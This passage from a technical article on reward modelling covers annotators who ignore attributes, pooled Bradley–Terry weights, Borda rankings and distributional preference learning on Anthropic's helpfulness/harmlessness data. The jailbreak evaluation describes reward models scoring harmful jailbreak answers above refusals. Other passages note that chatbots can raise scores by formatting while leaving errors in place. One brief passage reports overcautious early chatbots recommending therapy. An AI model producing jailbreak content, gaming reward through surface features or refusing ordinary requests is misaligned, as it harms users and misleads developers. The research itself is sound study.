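| Slowed-down time | 15.6% | 2.4% | 0.0% | −0.058 | −0.100 |
| Running cost | 28.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% | −0.192 | −0.432 |
| Toll | 8.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% | −0.184 | −0.473 |
| Variability of travel time | 29.8% | 29.3% | 9.3% | −0.015 | −0.007 |

Drivers who said they had ignored an attribute still gave it a nonzero weight. Those who said they had ignored the toll gave it about 40% of the weight that other drivers did. For free-flowing time and variability, the weights did not differ significantly between the two groups. Statements like these can identify people who are likely to care less about an attribute, but they do not justify setting anyone's weight to zero.

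The two methods also identified mostly different people. Each classified about 30% of drivers as ignoring variability, but only 9.3% of drivers were in both groups, close to the 8.7% expected by chance. Hess and Hensher preferred the inferred groups because the weights estimated separately for these groups were indistinguishable from zero. This is weak support, since they had selected these drivers for choices that showed no clear response to the attribute. They also describe their cut-off of two as rather arbitrary.

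In a later paper, *Making use of respondent reported processing information to understand attribute importance*, Hess and Hensher (2013) stopped treating respondents' statements that they ignored an attribute as facts about attention. Their new model gives each person an unobserved level of importance for each attribute, which affects both the attribute's weight in the person's choices and the chance that they say they ignored it. Among 237 drivers from the Sydney survey, lower importance went with a smaller weight and a greater chance of reporting that the attribute was ignored. If annotators are similar, a developer could ask them what they ignored and use the answers as clues to how much weight they give each attribute.

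### Recording where people look

Eye tracking does not depend on participants' memory or honesty. *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity* (Grebitus and Roosen, 2018) reports two eye-tracking experiments in laboratories in the United States, with 109 and 117 participants, that varied the number of products and attributes in each choice. Participants overlooked single attributes and sometimes whole products. They overlooked more attributes when choosing among more products, so the paper recommends offering two products instead of four. Annotators who compare two chatbot answers already choose between only two options, but they have far more text to read.

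An analyst who uses eye movements to measure non-attendance must decide how much looking counts as attention. In *Using Eye-Tracking to Account for Attribute Non-Attendance in Choice Experiments*, Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues (2017) tracked the eye movements of 81 coffee buyers as they made eight choices between packages that differed in price and in labels such as Fair Trade. The researchers classed a buyer as ignoring a label if the buyer looked at it too few times in more than half of the choices. When a single fixation (a brief pause of the gaze) was enough to count as attention, between 12% and 23% of buyers were classed as ignoring each label. When two fixations were required, between 41% and 56% were.

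Van Loo and colleagues then checked whether attributes that buyers had apparently not looked at still affected their choices. They defined inattention in six ways and estimated a separate weight for each of the five attributes under each definition. Of the 30 weights, 13 were clearly different from zero, including the weight on price under all six definitions. Buyers may have read the price out of the corner of their eye, which the device does not register, or the device may have misjudged where they were looking. The other 17 weights may be zero, or they may be too small to detect with so few buyers.

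People also look at attributes without using them. *Visual Attention And Attribute Attendance In Multi‐Attribute Choice Experiments* (Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley, 2015) found that most participants looked at most attributes most of the time, and that only a minority consistently failed to look at some. Eye movements can therefore show that a person had the chance to take in an attribute, but not how much weight it had in the choice.

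### Careless answers

People who answer carelessly also appear to have small weights, because only the product of scale and weight can be estimated from choices. An annotator with a weight of 2 on accuracy and a scale of 0.2 looks the same as a careful one with a weight of 0.4 and a scale of 1. As Hess and Hensher note in the 2013 paper, a choice model cannot separate random differences in scale from random differences in weights. If the model allows a weight of zero for each attribute, it may classify a careless annotator as ignoring all of them.

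Choices can still show whether a person's small weights occur together. In the Bay Area, the value people put on time in a vehicle was almost uncorrelated with the value they put on walking time (0.08) or cycling time (0.03). If differences in scale had produced most of the low values, people with a low value for one kind of time would usually have had low values for the others. The weak correlations are therefore some evidence against carelessness as the main cause, though they are uncertain too, with so few trips per person.

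### The case that people do ignore attributes

Yegoryan, Guhl and Klapper (2018), in *Inferring Attribute Non-Attendance Using Eye Tracking in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, agree that constrained models exaggerate non-attendance but argue that it is still common. They analysed two earlier experiments, in which 59 students chose between coffee makers and 70 chose between laptops, each described by six attributes. Their model, like that of Hess and colleagues, allowed both zero weights and varying weights. It fitted better than a model with varying weights but no zeros, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Most students used only three or four attributes, and almost none used all six, even though every student had looked at every attribute at some point. Students were more likely to use the attributes they looked at more.

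The link with eye movements matters because it is evidence from outside the choices. *Decision heuristic or preference?* allows a similar check with health service managers. Those who had used the support service ignored its advice more often than newcomers did (37% against 12%), but the two groups ignored clinical assessments, which the service rarely carried out, about equally often. The researchers had expected that pattern. So the zero classes pick up real differences between people, but a small weight would explain the same evidence. People probably also look less at things they care about only a little, and experience may have taught the managers to value advice less without disregarding it entirely.

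Yegoryan and colleagues may have found more zeros than Hess and colleagues because they used a normal curve for the varying weights, which peaks at the average weight. If many students have weights just above zero, a normal curve fits them poorly, and the model can improve its fit by moving them to the zero class. A lognormal curve can fit these students without any zeros.

A better way to tell the two apart is to make the options differ more. In the example at the start of this section, annotators with a weight of 0.4 choose the more accurate answer 60% of the time when accuracy differs by one unit. If it differs by five units, they should choose it 88% of the time, while annotators who ignore accuracy would stay at 50%. Hess and colleagues likewise warn that a finding of non-attendance applies only to the range of levels the survey used. A developer who wants to know whether annotators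 ignore accuracy therefore has to include comparisons with serious errors as well as trivial ones.

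## A worked example: three annotators in ten check accuracy

Survey researchers disagree about how many people ignore an attribute completely, but they agree that weights vary widely between people. A pooled reward model replaces these weights with a single set. With unlimited data and a few assumptions, we can calculate that set exactly, and it differs from the population's average weights.

The example has two attributes, accuracy and formatting. Seventy per cent of annotators ignore accuracy, with weights of 0 on accuracy and 1 on formatting, written (0, 1). The other 30% check accuracy and have weights (3, 1). Everyone chooses by the logit formula. In each comparison, the two answers' differences in accuracy and formatting are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Annotators compare an unlimited number of random pairs, so more data would not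 shrink any of the errors below.

### What the pooled fit has to match

Write $X$ for the list of attribute differences in a comparison, $\beta$ for the weights of a randomly drawn annotator and $\hat\beta$ for the pooled weights. At the maximum of the likelihood, the slope with respect to every weight is zero. With unlimited data this condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X^\top\hat\beta)\,X\big]=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathbb{E}_\beta[\sigma(X^\top\beta)]\,X\big],$$

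where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average and $X^\top\beta$ is the weighted sum of the differences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, start from this moment equation. On the right is the share of annotators who choose the first answer, multiplied by the attribute differences and averaged over comparisons. On the left is the same quantity as the pooled model predicts it. This is the matching property of logistic regression from the opening section.

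The match holds only on average because no single set of weights reproduces the choices. When two answers have equal formatting and differ in accuracy by one unit, 95% of the annotators who check accuracy choose the more accurate one and half of the others do, so its overall share is 64%. If the difference is three units, the share rises only to 65%, because the annotators who ignore accuracy still choose at random. A logit model that fits the 64% would predict 84% for the larger difference, so the pooled weights are a compromise between comparisons.

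### From the moment equation to the pooled weights

Stein's lemma, a fact about normal curves, shows what the compromise is. For a standard normal variable $Z$ and a smooth function $g$ that does not grow too fast,

$$\mathbb{E}[Z\,g(Z)]=\mathbb{E}[g'(Z)].$$

The lemma follows from integration by parts, because the slope of the normal curve at $z$ is $-z$ times its height. For a vector $X$ of normal variables, the lemma becomes $\mathbb{E}[X\,g(X)]=\Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(X)]$. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes the variables' spreads and how they vary together, and $\nabla g$ lists the slopes of $g$ in each direction.

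Now let $g(X)=\sigma(X^\top\beta)$. Its slopes are $\sigma'(X^\top\beta)\,\beta$. Applying the lemma to both sides of the moment equation gives

$$\Sigma\;\mathbb{E}_X[\sigma'(X^\top\hat\beta)]\;\hat\beta=\Sigma\;\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\mathbb{E}_X[\sigma'(X^\top\beta)]\;\beta\big].$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ cancels as long as no attribute is an exact combination of the others. The average in front of $\hat\beta$ on the left is just a positive number, so

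$$\hat\beta\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}_\beta[w(\beta)\,\beta],\qquad w(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_X[\sigma'(X^\top\beta)].$$

This is Proposition 1 of Aouad and colleagues. The pooled weights point in the same direction as an average of everyone's weights, in which each person counts in proportion to a multiplier $w(\beta)$.

The multiplier $w(\beta)$ is the mean variance of a person's choices, because the slope $\sigma'(t)$ equals $\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$, the variance of a choice that goes one way with probability $\sigma(t)$. This variance is 0.25 for an even choice, 0.09 for one that goes the same way 90% of the time, and almost zero for a near-certain one, so people who choose decisively get less weight.

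### The pooled weights in the example

When attribute differences are independent standard normal, $X^\top\beta$ is normal with a standard deviation equal to the length of the weight vector, which is 1 for people who ignore accuracy and $\sqrt{3^2+1^2}\approx 3.16$ for people who check it. Numerical integration gives a multiplier of 0.2066 for the first group and 0.1103 for the second, so a person who checks accuracy counts a little over half as much as one who ignores it.

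The pooled weight on accuracy is proportional to 0.3 × 0.1103 × 3 ≈ 0.099, and the weight on formatting to 0.7 × 0.2066 + 0.3 × 0.1103 ≈ 0.178. Solving for their absolute size as well gives the last row of this table:

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on formatting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ignore accuracy (70%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| People who check accuracy (30%) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Population average | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
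| Pooled model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

The ratio is the amount of formatting that makes up for losing one unit of accuracy. It is three units for people who check accuracy and 0.9 on average across the population. A chatbot trained on the pooled model would give up a unit of accuracy for 0.56 units of formatting.

### Two answers in the wrong order

Suppose answer P is correct but unformatted (accuracy 1, formatting 0), and answer Q is wrong but well formatted (accuracy 0, formatting 0.8).

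| | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|
| People who ignore accuracy | 0 | 0.80 |
| People who check accuracy | 3 | 0.80 |
| Population average | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Pooled model | 0.48 | 0.68 |

P has the higher average utility, but the pooled model ranks Q higher. The same reversal occurs for any Q with formatting between 0.56 and 0.9. The pooled model and average utility rank about 7% of random pairs from this distribution differently.

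It is hard to tell from the choices alone that anything is wrong. P wins 31% of choices among people who ignore accuracy and 90% among people who check it, or about 49% overall, so counting votes on this pair would also put Q narrowly ahead. No analysis of this share alone could recover average utility. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that populations with different average utilities can produce identical choice shares. If every annotator scored Q 0.05 above P, P would again win about 49% of choices, but average utility would favour Q instead of P. A later section covers other ways of deciding between P and Q, which depend on how a developer thinks subgroups should be combined.

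### Dilution and discount

The ratio falls from 3 to 0.56 for two reasons. Including people with a weight of zero lowers it from 3 to 0.9, as would happen in any average. The smaller multiplier for decisive annotators then lowers it to 0.56. Because everyone in the example has the same weight on formatting, the pooled model has the ratio a plain average would give if 19% of annotators checked accuracy instead of 30%.

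Whether dilution is a mistake depends on why people ignored accuracy. If they are indifferent to it, 0.9 is the right ratio. If they value it as much as the annotators who checked it but wanted to save effort, the right ratio is 3, and the chatbot would still give up accuracy far too readily even with the discount removed.

The discount also limits how much a minority can influence the model by caring more. If the people who check accuracy gave it a weight of 10, the average ratio would rise from 0.9 to 3, but the pooled ratio would rise only from 0.56 to 0.75, and no weight could raise it past 0.83. When differences are normally distributed, the multiplier shrinks about as fast as the weights grow, so these annotators' contribution levels off instead of vanishing. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect for this case when they write that annotators with extreme weights are ignored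 in the limit.

Aouad and colleagues also give a starker case with only one pair of options. Seventy per cent of people score option 1 higher by 1 point, and the others score it lower by $M$ points. Even if the minority never chose option 1, it would win 0.7 × 73% ≈ 51% of choices. The pooled model therefore prefers option 1 however large $M$ is, while the loss in average utility grows without limit as $M$ increases. Nobody ignores an attribute here, so the whole error comes from the flattening of the logit curve. The estimator their paper is named after is meant to correct this error, and a later section reports how it performed.

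All of this assumes that one person's points are worth the same as another's. Choice data cannot confirm this because they show only the product of scale and weight. The people who check accuracy may answer 3.16 times as consistently as the others, with weights of (0.95, 0.32), a vector of length 1, before multiplying by this scale. Their choices would be exactly the same, but the population's average ratio would be 0.36, so the pooled model's 0.56 would give accuracy too much weight instead of too little. Calling the discount an error therefore assumes that people who choose more consistently care more.

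### When pooling does little harm

Changing the share of people who check accuracy gives the following results:

| Share who check accuracy | Average ratio | Pooled ratio | Random pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.17 | 4.0% |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.56 | 7.1% |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.04 | 5.6% |
| 70% | 2.10 | 1.66 | 3.1% |
| 90% | 2.70 | 2.48 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0% |

The pooled model and the average disagree most when about 30% of annotators check accuracy, and they agree when everyone has the same weights. The pooled model ranks P and Q in the wrong order when between 27% and 41% of annotators check accuracy. Above 41%, both the pooled model and the average favour P.

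Pooling also recovers the average ratio if the groups want different things but are equally decisive. Suppose half of the annotators have weights (2, 0) and half have (0, 2). Each annotator ignores one attribute, but both groups have the same multiplier, so the pooled model correctly weighs the two attributes equally. People who ignore every attribute, like the non-attending class in the coastal surveys, do not change the ratio either, because their zero weights add nothing to the sum in Proposition 1.

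Aouad and colleagues prove that, when attribute differences are independent standard normal variables, pooling recovers the right direction under a more general condition. Each person's deviation from the average weights has a part along the average and a part at right angles to it. The condition is that, for any given value of the part along the average, the perpendicular part is as likely to point in any direction as in the opposite one. The perpendicular contributions then cancel.

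A pooled model can get the relative weights wrong even when people's weights are symmetric around the average. In the paper's counterexample, half of people have weights (2, −1) and half have (0, 1), so the average is (1, 0) and the second attribute has zero weight on average. But the people with (2, −1) are more decisive and have less influence on the pooled model, so it gives the second attribute a positive weight, about 23% as large as the weight on the first.

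The pooled ratio also depends on how much the answers differ. When differences are small, even people with large weights choose almost evenly, so everyone's multiplier is close to 0.25. If all attribute differences in the main example were a tenth as large, the pooled ratio would be 0.89, almost the same as the average. If they were ten times as large, it would be 0.36. Small differences therefore keep the pooled ratio close to the average, but they also make each choice less informative, and a developer needs large differences to tell people who ignore accuracy from people who care about it a little.

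### When accurate answers also tend to be tidy

So far accuracy and formatting have varied independently, but in real answers they may be correlated, for instance because a more capable chatbot is better at both. Proposition 1 holds for any covariance $\Sigma$, so if the differences are normal and the model represents both attributes, correlation alone changes only the multipliers and does not move credit from one attribute to the other. With a correlation of 0.5, people who check accuracy often find that both attributes favour the same answer, which makes them more decisive, and the pooled ratio falls from 0.56 to 0.51. With a correlation of −0.5, the ratio rises to 0.62.

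Credit does move if the model lacks one of the attributes. Stein's lemma shows how much. In a model with formatting alone, each person's contribution to the formatting weight is no longer $w(\beta)\,\beta_{\text{format}}$ but

$$w(\beta)\,(\beta_{\text{format}}+\rho\,\beta_{\text{accuracy}}),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. With $\rho=0.5$, the pooled weight on formatting is 0.90 if the model also has accuracy and 1.09 if it doesn't. The extra 0.19 is credit for accuracy. The same thing happens in the other direction. If a developer fitted a model with accuracy alone to the people who ignore accuracy, it would have a weight of 0.43 on accuracy, because tidy answers, which these people like, also tend to be accurate.

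A reward model can lack an attribute in this sense if its internal representation does not capture whether an answer is true. Its predictions may still be good on answers like those in the training data, but they become worse once training pushes the chatbot towards high scores, since the easiest way to raise the score may be to improve the formatting and leave the errors in place. Annotators who cannot check facts may similarly choose tidy answers because these are usually right, in which case part of the weight they give to formatting reflects a preference for accuracy.

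### Reversing a unanimous preference

When differences are normally distributed, the pooled model scores one answer above another whenever every annotator does, because its weights are an average of the annotators' own weights with positive multipliers. Real comparisons may not follow a normal distribution. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the general case, in which the Bradley–Terry fit is the closest available match to the choice shares, with each pair counting according to how often annotators compare it. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A close match overall can still put individual pairs in the wrong order.

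Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that these can include pairs on which everyone agrees. They assume that each annotator scores answers by a weighted sum of attributes and that the reward is also a weighted sum. Their construction uses six answers, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, note that four are enough. A four-answer example is easy to calculate. Suppose two thirds of annotators like long answers and care even more about accuracy, with weights of 1 on length and 2 on accuracy. The other third prefer short answers and ignore accuracy, with weights of −1 on length and 0 on accuracy. Everyone compares every pair and always picks the answer with the higher score. Length and accuracy are measured relative to answer C.

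| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Score, two thirds | Score, one third | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

D is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate than C. Both groups prefer D, the majority because it is more accurate and the minority because it is shorter. But the pooled model, with weights of about 0.33 on length and 0.21 on accuracy, ranks C first.

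The two groups disagree on the other five pairs, and those pairs determine the weights. A beats B and B beats C, each by two votes to one. A and B differ only by one unit of length, while B and C differ by one unit of length and one of accuracy. Length therefore explains most of the voting, leaving little for accuracy to explain. C and D are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit, whereas changing the weights enough to rank them correctly would worsen the fit on the other pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy say such failures generally happen because comparisons with large differences, or in directions that are common in the data, dominate the fit.

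The theorem of Ge and colleagues covers most convex loss functions, not only the Bradley–Terry one. Their published proof contains a wrong value for one set of weights, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, confirm that the result holds once the value is corrected. A more flexible reward does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy construct similar failures for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer. They also show, under suitable assumptions, that a linear reward respects unanimity when comparisons point equally in all directions and all differences have the same length. Unanimity would also hold if each answer's score could be set independently, as Halpern and colleagues explain through a link to the Borda count, a voting rule discussed in the next section. But a reward model has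 to score answers it has never seen, so it cannot set each score independently.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Nasipuri and colleagues used data in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic under deliberation. They fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward to 500 such groups at a time. This reward reversed 2.2% of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.7% of those on which only a majority did. Another linear model, designed to avoid such reversals, cut these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%, so most of the reversals came from the fitting method, not from restricting the reward to a weighted sum. The comparison favours the second model, because it was tested on the rankings used to fit it and on the errors it was designed to reduce. Agreement among five people is also a much weaker condition than agreement among all annotators, and Halpern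 and colleagues concede that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice.

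## Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a dataset of chatbot comparisons in which it asked annotators to judge which answer was more helpful in some comparisons and which was more harmful in others. Most such datasets do not record which attributes each annotator ignored. With this one, researchers can pool the two parts and check whether a method detects the difference in criteria, because they already know what it is.

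### How Anthropic collected the data

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers, most of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's language models. At each turn they saw two responses and chose one. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with any text-based task, such as writing or getting advice, and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, so the response they did not choose counts as the better one.

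| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Same kind of model, with an early reward model picking the best of several drafts | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained on the feedback | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, points out that workers in the harmlessness task were to consider only harm, but had no explicit guidelines on what counted. The longer helpfulness instructions warned that the models invent facts, websites and statistics, and asked workers to check specific claims. Bai and colleagues did not expect much checking, and found that workers often preferred responses with broken links, so the instructions were evidently not enough to make them attend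 to accuracy.

The two criteria also overlapped, because the helpfulness instructions said that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Workers judging helpfulness were therefore not supposed to ignore harm completely.

When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on either the helpfulness or the harmlessness comparisons and tested it on the other set, it agreed with the workers far less than half the time. It would have agreed about half the time if helpfulness and harm were unrelated, but the two conflict. When someone asks how to rob a bank, for example, the more helpful answer is usually the more harmful one.

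Reward models trained on both parts nevertheless did well on both. Bai and colleagues suggest that such a model may first classify the request and then apply the matching criterion. This is easy because most requests in the harmlessness part are attempts to provoke harm. Combining the criteria still caused trouble in the next stage of training, when some early chatbots recommended therapy to any user who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed it by using more helpfulness prompts.

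### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used these data to study what they call hidden context, meaning any information that affects annotators' choices but that the reward model does not receive as input. It may be the annotator's identity, the criterion they used, or the day of the week. If $z$ stands for the hidden context and $u(a,z)$ for the score of response $a$ in that context, the share of choices that $a$ wins against $b$ is

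$$P(a\succ b)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathbf{1}\{u(a,z)>u(b,z)\}\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and a tie counts as one half. The variable $z$ can also include random errors.

Attribute non-attendance is a case of hidden context in which $z$ records the attributes the annotator considered. In the Anthropic data, $z$ is the criterion for the comparison, either helpfulness or harmlessness, although it can often be inferred from the request.

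### Why a flexible reward model ranks by Borda score

The worked example in the previous section restricted the reward to a weighted sum of attributes. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, a Bradley–Terry model that can give every response any score. Fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn responses, this model ranks them by their Borda scores. The Borda score of a response $y$ is its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative $c$:

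$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_c\big[P(y\succ c)\big].$$

The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the maximum of the likelihood, the slope with respect to each response's score $r(y)$ is zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(c))\big]=\mathbb{E}_c\big[P(y\succ c)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The left-hand side is $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_c[\sigma(t-r(c))]$. Because $f$ is the same for every response and always increases with $t$, one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The proof assumes the best-fitting scores are finite, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees.

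Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that the choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. The proof doesn't need that assumption, so the result also covers annotators who disagree.

An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how the Borda order can differ from the order of average utility:

| Response | Scores | Average utility | Borda score |
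|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 from 60% of people, 0 from 40% | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 from 90% of people, 1 from 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 from everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The 10% who give B a score of 1 all give A a 0. A therefore beats both B and C in 60% of choices, and B beats C in 90%. If comparing a response with itself counts as a tie, A's Borda score is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or 0.57, and B's is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3, or 0.60. In every pair, the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility, but the reward model ranks B above A.

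B wins because Borda scores depend only on how each person ranks the responses. Among A's supporters, the seven-point gap between A and B counts as one place in the ranking, and so does the one-point gap between B and C. An annotator who cares intensely about an attribute therefore can't move a response further up the ranking than one who barely cares. The weighted-sum model similarly limited the influence of strong preferences by giving less weight to people who choose decisively.

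The Borda order also depends on which alternatives the annotators see. A comes first if C makes up less than a quarter of the sampled responses, and B comes first if C makes up more, even though nobody's opinion has changed. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimization has the same property. In one of the paper's examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda score.

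Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can also exploit a Borda ranking by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall to 0.40 and A would rank first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order by average utility if people's deviations from the average score are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response, apart from some unusual distributions. Differences in criteria are likely to violate this condition, because annotators who judge only helpfulness and annotators who judge only harm may agree about a cake recipe but disagree about instructions for a burglary.

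### Predicting a distribution instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a remedy. It gives each response a range of possible scores, and a wide range suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the response.

The first version of the method describes the range by a normal curve. For each response $a$, the model predicts a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $s_a$. The probability that $a$ beats $b$ is then

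$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $t$. The second version, called categorical, uses ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 and predicts a probability for each. To find the chance that $a$ beats $b$, it adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which $a$ has the higher score, plus half the probability of a tie. Training uses maximum likelihood, as for an ordinary reward model.

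Both versions treat the scores of the two responses as independent draws, although a single annotator judged both. Suppose annotators differ widely in how highly they score A and B, but each scores A slightly higher. A would win every comparison, whereas independent draws from two wide, overlapping ranges would have B win sometimes. The predicted range therefore reflects disagreement about how responses compare, but not differences that raise or lower both scores together.

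A developer can avoid disputed responses by ranking responses on a low quantile of the score distribution instead of its mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the 0.01 quantile, the score below which only 1% of the distribution lies. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, this is about $\mu-2.33s$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful answer has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1, while a refusal has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The harmful answer ranks first by mean and should win 64% of comparisons. But its 0.01 quantile is −1.13 and the refusal's is −0.13, so the risk-averse ranking puts the refusal first.

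### Testing it on jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained reward models on the original labels, but the models could infer from the request which criterion applied. To hide the criterion, the researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the workers, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time. This is low for a choice between two options, though Bai and colleagues had found about the same agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the workers.

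The researchers then trained reward models by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, on the comparisons labelled for helpfulness, on those labelled for harmlessness, or on both. They measured each reward model's helpfulness accuracy and jailbreak rate. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the model gave the higher score to the response that workers found more helpful. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The researchers had 187 such prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response from ChatGPT or Claude, and the jailbreak rate is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher.

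| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

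The standard model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful response in 47 of the 187 pairs, about a quarter. The two versions that predicted a distribution had higher jailbreak rates than the standard model when responses were ranked by their mean rewards. Risk-averse ranking cut the categorical version's harmful choices to 25, but lowered its helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. It cut the normal-curve version's harmful choices only to 38.

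In one pair, the prompt asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The standard model preferred the article to a refusal. The normal-curve model also gave the article a higher mean reward, but it predicted a wider range of rewards for the article, so the refusal scored higher at the low quantile.

To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between responses:

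$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_a)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_a)+\mathbb{E}[s_a^2]}.$$

A low $r^2$ means that much of the variation is within the predicted ranges.

| Training labels | $r^2$, normal curve | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Combining the criteria lowered $r^2$ in both versions. But an $r^2$ of 0.53 corresponds to mixed criteria in the normal-curve version and to a single criterion in the categorical one, so a developer with only one dataset could not tell from $r^2$ whether its annotators had used different criteria.

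The experiment is good evidence that the method can detect a strong conflict between criteria, but weaker evidence that it makes chatbots safer. The researchers did not train a chatbot with any of these reward models, and a chatbot trained to score highly may produce harmful answers unlike those in the 187 pairs. They also deliberately hid the criterion. A developer who knows the criterion can train separate models for helpfulness and harm and decide how to combine them. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention this option but do not compare their method with it.

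### What later work confirmed and corrected

The 2023 experiment did not test whether the method detects disagreement between real annotators who have the same instructions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied such disagreement in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Excluding the mildest disagreements, annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Standard reward models scored the two responses about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even if the models were trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

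Their distributional models separated disputed from undisputed pairs better than standard ones did, improving AUROC by 0.16. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random undisputed one. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found a similar link with a model that can predict distributions with more than one peak, which it did more often on examples where human ratings disagreed more. A normal curve has only one peak, so it cannot represent two opposed camps with few people between them.

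Zhang and colleagues' findings also cast doubt on risk-averse ranking as a general policy. Over three quarters of the disagreements they examined involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Ranking by a low quantile penalises responses for any disagreement, even one about whether to use bullet points. It worked on jailbreaks because the annotators' criteria differed over harm.

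Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the normal-curve version predicts the same choices if every mean and standard deviation is doubled. Doubling them all doesn't change the risk-averse ranking or $r^2$ either. But annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so the model would fit the comparisons equally well if the doubling applied to only some prompts. A wider range on one prompt than on another therefore need not mean more disagreement, and $r^2$ may be misleading too, because it combines prompts.

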